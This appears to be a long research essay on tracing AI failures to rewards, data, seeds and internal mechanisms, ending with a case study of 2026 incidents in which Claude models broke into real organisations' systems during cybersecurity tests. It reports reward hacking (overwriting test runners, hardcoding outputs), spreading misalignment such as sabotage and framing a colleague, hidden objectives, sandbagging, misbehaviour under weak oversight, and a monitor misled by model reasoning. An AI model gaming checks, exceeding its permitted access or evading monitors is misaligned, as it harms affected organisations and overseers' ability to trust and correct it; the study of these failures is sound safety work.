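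Langosco and colleagues' maze agent preferred colour to shape in 89% of 102 test runs, but they didn't retrain it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in simpler mazes and found a more specific explanation. The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. When the test offered a yellow gem and a green line, instead of a yellow gem and a red line, many agents chose the line. Replacing the textured backgrounds with black ones in both training and testing made the results for red and green lines much more similar, although the reward hadn't changed.

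### Extra levels or an extra answer

In the coin, cheese and monster experiments, the reward was correct and changing the data changed the result. These results don't settle whether the data counts as part of the specification. Langosco and colleagues write that more diverse training may be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour.

The *CoinRun* paper shows that designers can supply the same missing information in another way. The ACE algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between two pictures of success, which gave the agent a single bit of information. An agent that trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version without that bit, which pursued both goals, got it in 65.42%, and the standard agent in 59.13%. (The algorithm is proprietary, and people from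 the company that owns it helped run the test.)

Designers can tell an agent what they want by adding training levels or by answering a question about the goal. Someone who counts only the answer as part of the specification is classifying the information by its form. The retraining results are the same however the information is classified, and an incident report can state that the coin never moved in training and that agents trained with a few moved coins did much better.

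### A flawed reward whose effects spread

A flawed reward and a model's generalisation can also cause a failure together. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, a form of specification gaming known as reward hacking. The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in ways that the coding tasks had never rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but the wider misbehaviour did not follow.

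Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code. They measured wider misbehaviour with ten scores. One was how often the model, working as a trading assistant, fabricated a legal violation by a colleague to expand its own role.

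| Training | Cheats on the coding tests | Misbehaves more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Yes | Much more |
| Exploitable tests, with a prompt that permits cheating | Yes | Little more |
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | Little more |

The exploitable tests caused the cheating, and giving the model permission to cheat didn't prevent it. The wider misbehaviour required both the loopholes and the original prompt, because closing the loopholes or changing the prompt would have prevented it. Jose and Stastny suggest that a model's earlier training on ordinary text links cheating with bad character in general, so a model that learns to cheat also learns other bad traits unless the prompt makes the cheating legitimate.

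With the prompt, the wider effects of the faulty reward largely disappeared, but the fault itself remained. Training still rewarded code that didn't solve the problem, which is not what designers of a coding task want. So the prompt didn't repair the specification, even though it made the instructions agree with the reward.

In another experiment, they first trained the model on about 19,000 artificial documents before giving it the coding tasks. The documents described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave such answers significantly more often. Learning to cheat without prior training on the documents had no meaningful effect of this kind, so the effect of the same flawed reward depended on the model's earlier training.

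Those lessons are hard to predict. Jose and Stastny also wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model trained on them approved of reward hacking when asked, even under pressure to change its answer. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents.

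Other teams have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, studied four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied across models and tests. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The models scored only a few per cent on many of the tests, so there was often little misbehaviour to prevent.

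Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found essentially no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of exploitable tasks and let the models discover the loopholes. GPT-OSS learned to replace the test-running program with a dummy that always reported success. The models weren't immune to broad misalignment, since both can develop it when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour. Even telling GPT-OSS during training that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model did not make its misbehaviour spread.

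A flawed reward is therefore not enough by itself to make misalignment spread. Yudelson and Ivanov's possible explanations include the variety of their tasks, the lack of documents about reward hacking, and training that was too weak. A low score also doesn't prove that nothing spread. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such misalignment so that it appears only in response to particular triggers.

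### Estimating the effect of an example

Retraining takes a lot of computation even for small agents. Each of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's runs took about 40 hours on a graphics processor in the original maze and 40 minutes in their simpler version. They call such experiments infeasible for frontier models. A developer can shorten retraining by restarting from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, but the result covers only the training after that point.

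Training-data attribution is a cheaper substitute. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The classic method, called influence functions, uses the formula

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta^*, z_m)$$

Here $\phi$ measures the behaviour, $w_m$ is the weight given to example $z_m$, $\theta^*$ is the trained model's parameters, and $\ell$ is the model's error on the example. The last factor shows how changing each parameter would affect that error, and so which way training on the example moves the parameters. The first factor shows which way moving them would increase the behaviour. If the two directions agree, training on the example increases the behaviour. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training error rises as the parameters move, so its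 inverse adjusts for how easily they can move in each direction.

The formula describes a tiny change to a fully trained model. Removing thousands of examples is a much larger change. $H$ is also far too big to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers use approximations. Some newer methods compare activations instead of gradients. *Concept Influence* describes approximations that are more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods, with competitive results when the training and test material are similar.

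Researchers can check any of these estimates by removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They first fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 45% of their test questions, most of which had nothing to do with careers. For each set of examples they removed, they retrained the model with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

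| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest estimated influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest estimated influence | Almost 55% |

The estimates are informative, but five percentage points is a modest improvement for removing a fifth of the data. They also depend on the model used. Rankings from other models worked less well for choosing what to remove from OLMo's data, and for two of the three kinds of advice, rankings from different models were sometimes negatively correlated. Paulo and colleagues add that the method doesn't explain why an example matters or how examples interact. Missing interactions is a serious limitation for anyone looking for joint causes, because if either of two groups of examples is enough to teach a habit, giving one group slightly less weight may change almost nothing.

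### Wrong labels and missing examples

Attribution can provide good evidence of bad feedback. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. An earlier checkpoint had refused them. The change came from a training stage that used pairs of answers, one marked preferred and the other rejected. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched the change in the model's behaviour, as measured in its activations.

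Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating that stage of training cut harmful compliance by 63%, while swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused, so Goodfire suspects systematic mislabelling. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model read every pair.

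Swapped pairs train the model to refuse, so they would probably reduce compliance even if the original labels had not caused that compliance. The larger effect of swapping is therefore not additional proof that the labels were wrong. The content of the pairs is better evidence, but judging it requires knowing what the designers wanted. In one highly ranked pair, the preferred response was a poem that mocked a public figure's appearance. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, it was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and some people would call this second label the mistake.

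Thin coverage is harder to find this way because an attribution method can only rank examples that exist. In the coin agent's original training, every reward was correct. A ranking might identify the levels that did most to teach the agent to run right, but it wouldn't reveal that no level had the coin anywhere but the right-hand end. An investigator would have to notice the gap, add levels with the coin elsewhere and retrain. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes similar gaps in language models' training data. In one example, GPT-5.1 contradicted a user who had stated a true fact, apparently because some feature of the prompt triggered a habit of rebuttal. The paper concludes that such failures often come from imbalanced or underspecified blocks of data.

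Removing the top-ranked examples can also fail to help even when coverage isn't thin. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied Goodfire's method to a model that agreed too readily with users. Removing 60,000 examples did not reduce the habit, which suggests that it came from many examples that each contributed a little. A search only for raters' marks in favour of flattery could miss such a source.

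Developers have sometimes traced failures in their own models to the training data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites a case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real. Outsiders could study OLMo in this way because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the preference data, checkpoints and training recipes as well as the finished model.

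### Habits from an earlier stage

Language models are trained in several stages, and removing data from one stage may not remove a habit that the model also learns in another. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven behaviours from a small-scale version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. For every behaviour except refusal, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. The model kept telling users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the documents contained such wording. Stripping the bold formatting from the training documents didn't stop the model from using it.

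The data-filtering methods had some success in a control test. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.72% of the time. When a language model chose half of these documents for removal, the rate fell to zero. Influence functions reduced it only to 12.15%, compared with 13.94% for random removal.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already acquired most of the seven behaviours in an earlier stage, as parts of an assistant's character, and that fine-tuning mainly brought that character out. Even training on coding problems alone produced most of them. The earlier stage included a dataset from which Ai2 later built some of the fine-tuning data, so the same material could have taught a habit twice. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, at least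 for the remarks about feelings. This resembles the either-suffices model, so the final stage may have done harm even if correcting it alone brings no improvement.

### Luck in training

Two runs with the same reward and data can produce different models. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained batches of agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determined each agent's starting weights and which mazes it practised on. Some agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, and others preferred the gem. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

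Random seeds affect language models too. Golechha and colleagues trained OLMo 7B twice with the same recipe, and the two models framed their colleague in 65% and 39% of tests. If those figures had come from one run with a flawed reward and one with a corrected one, a developer might well have credited the correction. *Steering RL Training*, which compares remedies for reward hacking, calls multiple seeds critical for judging those remedies.

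This takes much more computation when failures are rare. If a recipe produces a certain failure once in 500 runs, the failure probably won't appear in 20 further runs, since $0.998^{20} \approx 0.96$. A developer who changed the reward for those runs might think the change had worked. The developer would need about 1,500 runs of the original recipe for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. Those runs would take roughly 1,000 hours of processor time in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original maze.

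### From a recipe to one model's failure

A developer who knows how often each training recipe fails may still not know what caused a particular failure. Suppose 65% of runs fail with the original reward and 40% with a corrected one. If 100 seeds were each used once with each reward, there would be 105 failures in total, so at least five seeds would fail both times. At most 40 could. Correcting the reward would therefore have prevented between 25 and 60 of the 65 original failures, which means the probability that the flawed reward was necessary for any one of them is between 38% and 92%.

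In general, if a fraction $p_1$ of runs fails with the original reward and $p_0$ with the corrected one, the share of the original failures that needed the flawed reward lies between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

More runs would make the estimates of $p_1$ and $p_0$ more precise, but would not remove the gap between these limits. If the corrected reward never leads to failure, both limits are 1 and the gap closes. An experiment in which the failure disappears completely is therefore much more informative than one in which it becomes less common.

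The developer could also repeat the failed run with the same seed and the corrected reward. But in reinforcement learning, changing the reward soon changes what the agent does, so the same random numbers apply to different situations. The new run produces one possible model, and a slightly different correction might have produced another.

Showing that a kind of training can produce a failure says even less about the cause of a particular incident when observers are only guessing that the model involved was trained that way. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations of recent security incidents, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which the checkpoint it started from never did. The researchers concluded only that reward hacking was a "plausible risk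 factor" behind the real incidents. The starting checkpoint had received none of the additional training, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the exploitable rewards. To show that such rewards caused a real incident, an investigator would need the training record of the model involved.

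## What looking inside the model can settle

A training record shows how a model acquired a habit. The model's weights and activations may show what it was doing when that habit led to a failure, so they mainly help with the question of motive. Behaviour alone can't show whether the coin agent's goal is to go right, or whether its goal is to collect coins and it fails to detect the misplaced ones, but someone with the weights could at least look for signs of either.

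### Seeing the coin and using it

An investigator could start by testing whether the agent registers a misplaced coin. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the input from a network's activations. The investigator would record the activations while the agent plays levels with coins in various places, then train the probe to predict whether a coin is in view. If even a good probe can't detect the misplaced coins, the agent probably overlooks them, and running past them was a mistake. If the probe does detect them, the network contains the information, but the agent may not use it.

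Researchers can test whether the agent uses its information about the coin by overwriting some of the network's activations as it runs and watching how the output changes. If erasing every trace of the coin never changes the agent's moves, the network represents the coin but doesn't use that information to choose moves, which suggests a wrong goal.

Interventions also allow an experiment that no redesigned level can replace. Suppose a certain pattern of activations appears when a coin is beside the wall but not when it is elsewhere. Researchers could insert that pattern at the position of a misplaced coin. An agent whose objective is to get coins should then turn towards the coin, while one whose objective is to go right should keep going right.

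### Knowing that an action is unwanted

Shah and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, so it matters whether a model represented its action as unwanted. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, sometimes bypassed a check to avoid fixing type errors. Researchers could train a probe on clear cases of permitted and forbidden actions, then apply it when the model takes this shortcut. A strong "forbidden" signal would suggest that the model knew it was breaking the rules. If the probe works in this kind of situation, the absence of that signal would suggest that the model thought the shortcut was acceptable.

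*Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, points out that linear probes, the simplest kind of probe, can only classify. They might indicate that a model has a misaligned objective but can't reveal what it is.

Even a correct signal can be hard to interpret. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) driving a behaviour while another represents a negative judgement of it. If the judgement never reaches the circuit driving the behaviour, it seems odd to say that the model acted in spite of it. Researchers would have to trace how information passes between the network's components to find out whether the judgement could have affected the behaviour.

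Failing to find a signal doesn't fully rule out misalignment either. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned even if its training taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good and that its developer is wrong. A probe for disapproval would find nothing in such a system.

### Goals as representations tied to value

The most direct evidence of a model's motive would be an internal representation of an outcome that drives the model's choices. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how valuable the policy estimates those outcomes to be. When other features are held constant, this correlation persists for a final goal but mostly disappears for an instrumental one, because the policy values an instrumental goal mainly as a means to something else.

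For example, the agent that collected too many keys earned reward only for opening chests. If its value estimate rises with each key even when no chests are left to open, keys have become a final goal. If the estimate does not rise in that case, keys are an instrumental goal, and the agent may have misjudged how many it needed.

Ngo cites a DeepMind game-playing agent in which one neuron activated when an opponent took the agent's flag and another activated when a teammate was holding a flag. Ngo argues that it would be strange if the agent's behaviour didn't treat a teammate holding a flag as better than an opponent taking the agent's flag. For the language model GPT-3, Ngo thought it was unknown whether the network estimated the value of different conversations at all.

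Correlation alone does not show that a representation drives the agent's behaviour, so an investigator would still have to change the representation and see whether the agent pursues something else. If changing a representation of keys redirects the agent towards or away from them, that suggests it learned the wrong goal. If changing a representation of the intended outcome redirects it, the fault more likely lies in its beliefs or skill. The search may also find no such representation. By Ngo's definition, a policy that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, so the question of its motives would not have the kind of answer people expect.

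### One agent with two proxies

The coin agent shows how hard the definition can be to apply. Its critic's value estimates peaked just before the end wall, but its actor ran through the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases and describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

By Ngo's definition, reaching the end wall looks like the agent's goal, because the critic's explicit value estimates track it. But the actor chooses the moves, and it makes no explicit value estimates. It has a goal only if it calculates values implicitly, which running right doesn't require. One could therefore say that the agent wants to reach the wall, that it wants to move right, or that it has a habit and no goal.

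Reading the wrong component could mislead an investigator. Langosco and colleagues note that an actor and a critic might diverge even when the critic has learned the true value function. An investigator who found that the critic assigned coins the correct value might then wrongly conclude that the agent had the right objective, even though the actor's choices did not depend on coins.

The critic's output is also ambiguous because it is a prediction of reward. A high value at the wall could mean that the agent's goal is to reach the wall, or that the agent expects to find a coin there. In training, the coin was always there. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each part of the image affects the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. That is consistent with a critic that values walls or one that treats a wall as a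 sign of a coin. An investigator could read the value estimates perfectly and still not know whether to call the error a wrong goal or a wrong belief.

### What auditors find with and without internal access

Researchers have tested whether internal access helps by hiding something in a model and asking investigators to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a reward model, or scoring system, with exploitable errors to train a language model to exploit such errors and conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. In a separate exercise, black-box access was not enough to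 identify models that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They combined two methods of planting the behaviour with two of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator could always chat with its target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

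| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a second AI model to write many different prompts. None of them needs access to the weights of the model being tested, but they all require more control over its input than an ordinary chat window provides.

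How much internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. For models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference for models that learned from demonstrations. With the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

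Some of the failures came from the investigator, not the tools. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features that people can often interpret. In a model that wrote expected test results into its code, they gave a useful clue by turning up features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. In another case, sparse autoencoders helped it detect opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs by having the model continue prewritten answers with varied prompts.

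Honesty steering changes a model's activations by adding a direction that researchers have associated with honest answers. The steered models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. A confession that researchers get by altering a model's activations is therefore weak evidence of what the model was trying to do.

### When the model explains itself badly

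A tool for looking inside a model can also seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by training 720 small models, each with a secret rule for making yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on a different rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

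In one illustration, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its decision depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high, but its false explanation cites an unauthorised user, a low trust score and a complex request. An investigator who believed the explanation would miss that the model misbehaves when monitoring is weak.

When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how a small change to each piece of information would affect the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these three mostly reflected what information was in the input, while the successful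 tools tracked which parts of it affected the decision. Similarly, finding the coin in the coin agent's activations doesn't show that the coin affects the agent's decisions.

They also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy rises by at most

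$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond everything else the investigator has. If the explanation already gives away the rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. An improvement of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, which is very little information. The formula can therefore show that a tool is redundant, but a large value of $I$ doesn't guarantee that an investigator will manage to use it.

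How researchers build their test models also affects these comparisons. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of Pando's models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose abilities recovered most, so its poor results in *Pando* may partly reflect damaged test models. This is a correlation, and it didn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with hidden biases. An internal readout revealed more about the race-biased models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about the gender-biased models that had kept more of their chat quality.

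In the same experiments, all three internal tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. But honesty steering made it harder to find a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. Without internal tools, the auditor did best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and interpretable part of a network, while a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. These audits also focus more on what a model does than on why. An auditor who reports that a medical model gives Asian patients low doses has succeeded, whether the model is pursuing low doses or has a false belief about what those patients need.

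### Two explanations of one network

An investigator who finds a mechanism inside a model may assume that no other fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to try the possibilities one by one. One network computed "exclusive or", which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

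There are several ways for a network to detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. These are different algorithms with the same results, much as two agents can make the same moves for different reasons.

To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers first guess which neurons hold one of its intermediate steps. They run the network on one input, replace those neurons' activations with the ones from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on their network, and both passed perfectly. In total, 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network's neurons passed every test.

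They also worked in the other direction, first finding a circuit that does the whole job alone and then interpreting its parts. The network contained 85 circuits that computed "exclusive or" perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

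These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they say somebody would have to show why the problem would disappear in larger models. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Having many explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it. An investigator asking about motive can also check whether the surviving explanations differ in any way that matters to that question. If they all imply that the coin has no effect on the agent's moves, the investigator doesn't need to choose between them. Multiple explanations become a problem when one includes a search for coins that goes wrong and another includes no search for coins at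 all.

### How much a translation can hide

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about the same kind of test, which depends on a map that translates a network's activations into the steps of an algorithm. Researchers usually require this map to be linear, which roughly means that they can read off each step as a weighted sum of activations. Sutter and colleagues examined what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complex.

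There is a proof that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily powerful, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under some fairly mild assumptions. The most important is that each layer of the network preserves all the information about the input. A sufficiently powerful map can use that information to compute the algorithm's steps itself, so the match reflects the map more than the network.

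The experiments, which went beyond the theorem, used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model had to name the recipient. The algorithm being tested starts by working out the order in which the names appear. With a powerful map, it matched untrained language models in 100% of tests, although these models couldn't do the task. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

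So the restriction to linear maps makes the test informative, but researchers disagree about how safe that restriction is. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that do so when trained to repeat sequences of symbols, but adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a variable that plays a causal role. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers who mostly search with linear tools would be slow to find the exceptions.

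### Whether internal structure supplies the missing assumption

Sutter and colleagues proved that any network fits any algorithm if one can choose the map between them freely. Their theorem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, which shows that any behaviour fits any goal if one can choose the planner freely. In both cases, the part people choose may end up containing everything they wanted to explain. Looking inside a model therefore still requires an assumption, but it is about how networks store information rather than how competently the model pursues its goals.

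One good reason to prefer the second assumption is that researchers can check it on networks with planted rules, where they know the right answer, without assuming anything about the goals of the model under investigation. Another is that it makes some implausible explanations, such as a planner that ignores its goal, much harder to maintain. If researchers find one representation of a target location, and changing it makes the agent navigate competently to a different place in level after level, then part of the network is working like a goal and the rest like a planner that responds to it.

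The objection is that a rule for reading representations doesn't determine which of them are goals. The critic's high value for the wall would be equally easy to read whether we called it a desire for the wall or an expectation of a coin. A simple map also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since Méloux and colleagues got their incompatible explanations with much simpler maps than those in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

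Internal evidence seems able to supply some of the information that behaviour doesn't. Interventions can show fairly directly whether a network registered a coin and whether that affected its moves. Inferring what the agent wanted still requires a view about what wanting is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adopts a modest one, treating motivations as simple factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. By that standard, an investigator who thinks a representation is a goal should be able to use it to predict what the model will do in situations that weren't used to find it.

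### One set of weights, two training histories

Better tools would not let this evidence answer the origin question. The coin agent's designers rewarded it for reaching the coin, whereas the careless designer discussed earlier rewarded it for reaching the wall. Suppose the agent touches both at the same instant in every training level, and the two training runs use the same starting weights, levels and random numbers. The two agents make the same first moves, receive the same rewards and undergo the same adjustment, so their weights still match. The same is true after every later adjustment, so the final weights are identical and no examination could reveal which designer produced them.

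A definition based on the feedback actually given would put both failures in the same class anyway. But the weights can also coincide when the feedback differs. Take a toy chatbot that gives each possible answer the score

$$s = w\,a + v\,c$$

where $a = 1$ if the answer agrees with the user, $c = 1$ if it is correct, and both are otherwise 0. Training adjusts $w$ and $v$ until the scores match the raters' marks.

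In one history, users are always right, and raters give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. Every mark is right, but an answer agrees with the user exactly when it is correct, so any $w$ and $v$ that add up to 1 will fit. If the chatbot's inductive bias makes it rely on agreement alone, it ends up with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. In the other history, users are sometimes wrong, and raters give 1 to every answer that agrees with the user, so only $w = 1$ and $v = 0$ will fit. The two chatbots are identical and both flatter a user who is wrong, but the first does so because of limited data and an inductive bias, and the second because of bad marks.

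The weights can still be useful evidence. If $w$ and $v$ had both been 0.5, we could have ruled out the second history, because those values don't fit its marks. A real network has billions of weights and probably keeps subtler traces of its training, which might make one history more likely than another. But to read those traces, an investigator would need to know what each kind of training tends to leave in that type of network, and would learn this mainly by training such networks. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, accordingly treats finding the origin of a suspicious behaviour as a task for training-data analysis, separate from examining weights and activations.

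Shah and colleagues (2025) hold that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned, at least for specific inputs. This is compatible with the argument about identical weights, because whatever determines how the two chatbots respond to a given input is in their weights. If one has a bad motive, the other has the same one. The weights are the right place to look for it, though current tools may be unable to find it. Whether the motive came from bad rewards depends instead on the rewards each chatbot received. The raters made mistakes only in the second history, where correcting them would have prevented the flattery.

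## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents as a worked case

A developer with the transcripts, the model and its training record can use all three to explain a failure. In September 2026, Anthropic published such an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. In fact, a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each:

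- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as that of its fictional target.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target, attacked an unrelated organisation instead, and stopped after recognising a real company.
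- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it ended up in another organisation's system.

Anthropic concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way, discounting signs that their surroundings were real, and recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. It studied the first three incidents in depth and the fourth only briefly.

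### How the explanation changed

Anthropic first gave a different explanation. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The models had been misinformed and arguably had good reason to think everything they encountered was simulated. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

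The transcripts of the three incidents did not change between July and September. In that time, the researchers read them more thoroughly, replayed them with edits, stopped them partway through to question the models, and examined the models' activations.

This work also changed which model looked worst. In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it carried on after recognising that its target was real. The internal research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic cautiously took as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when the researchers replayed that run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in other replays, but anyone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

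A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half of them.

### Three possible explanations

| Explanation | Documented | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| People misled the models and set up the tests badly | The false statement about internet access, the open connection and the lack of stated limits | Accurate instructions alone would have prevented every break-in |
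| The models carried over a false belief from training in simulations | Two of the models kept calling the real internet simulated, and many training environments are simulations | Training in simulations caused that belief |
| Training favoured finishing the task over caution | Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training some tasks that rewarded giving up | Including them would have prevented the incident |

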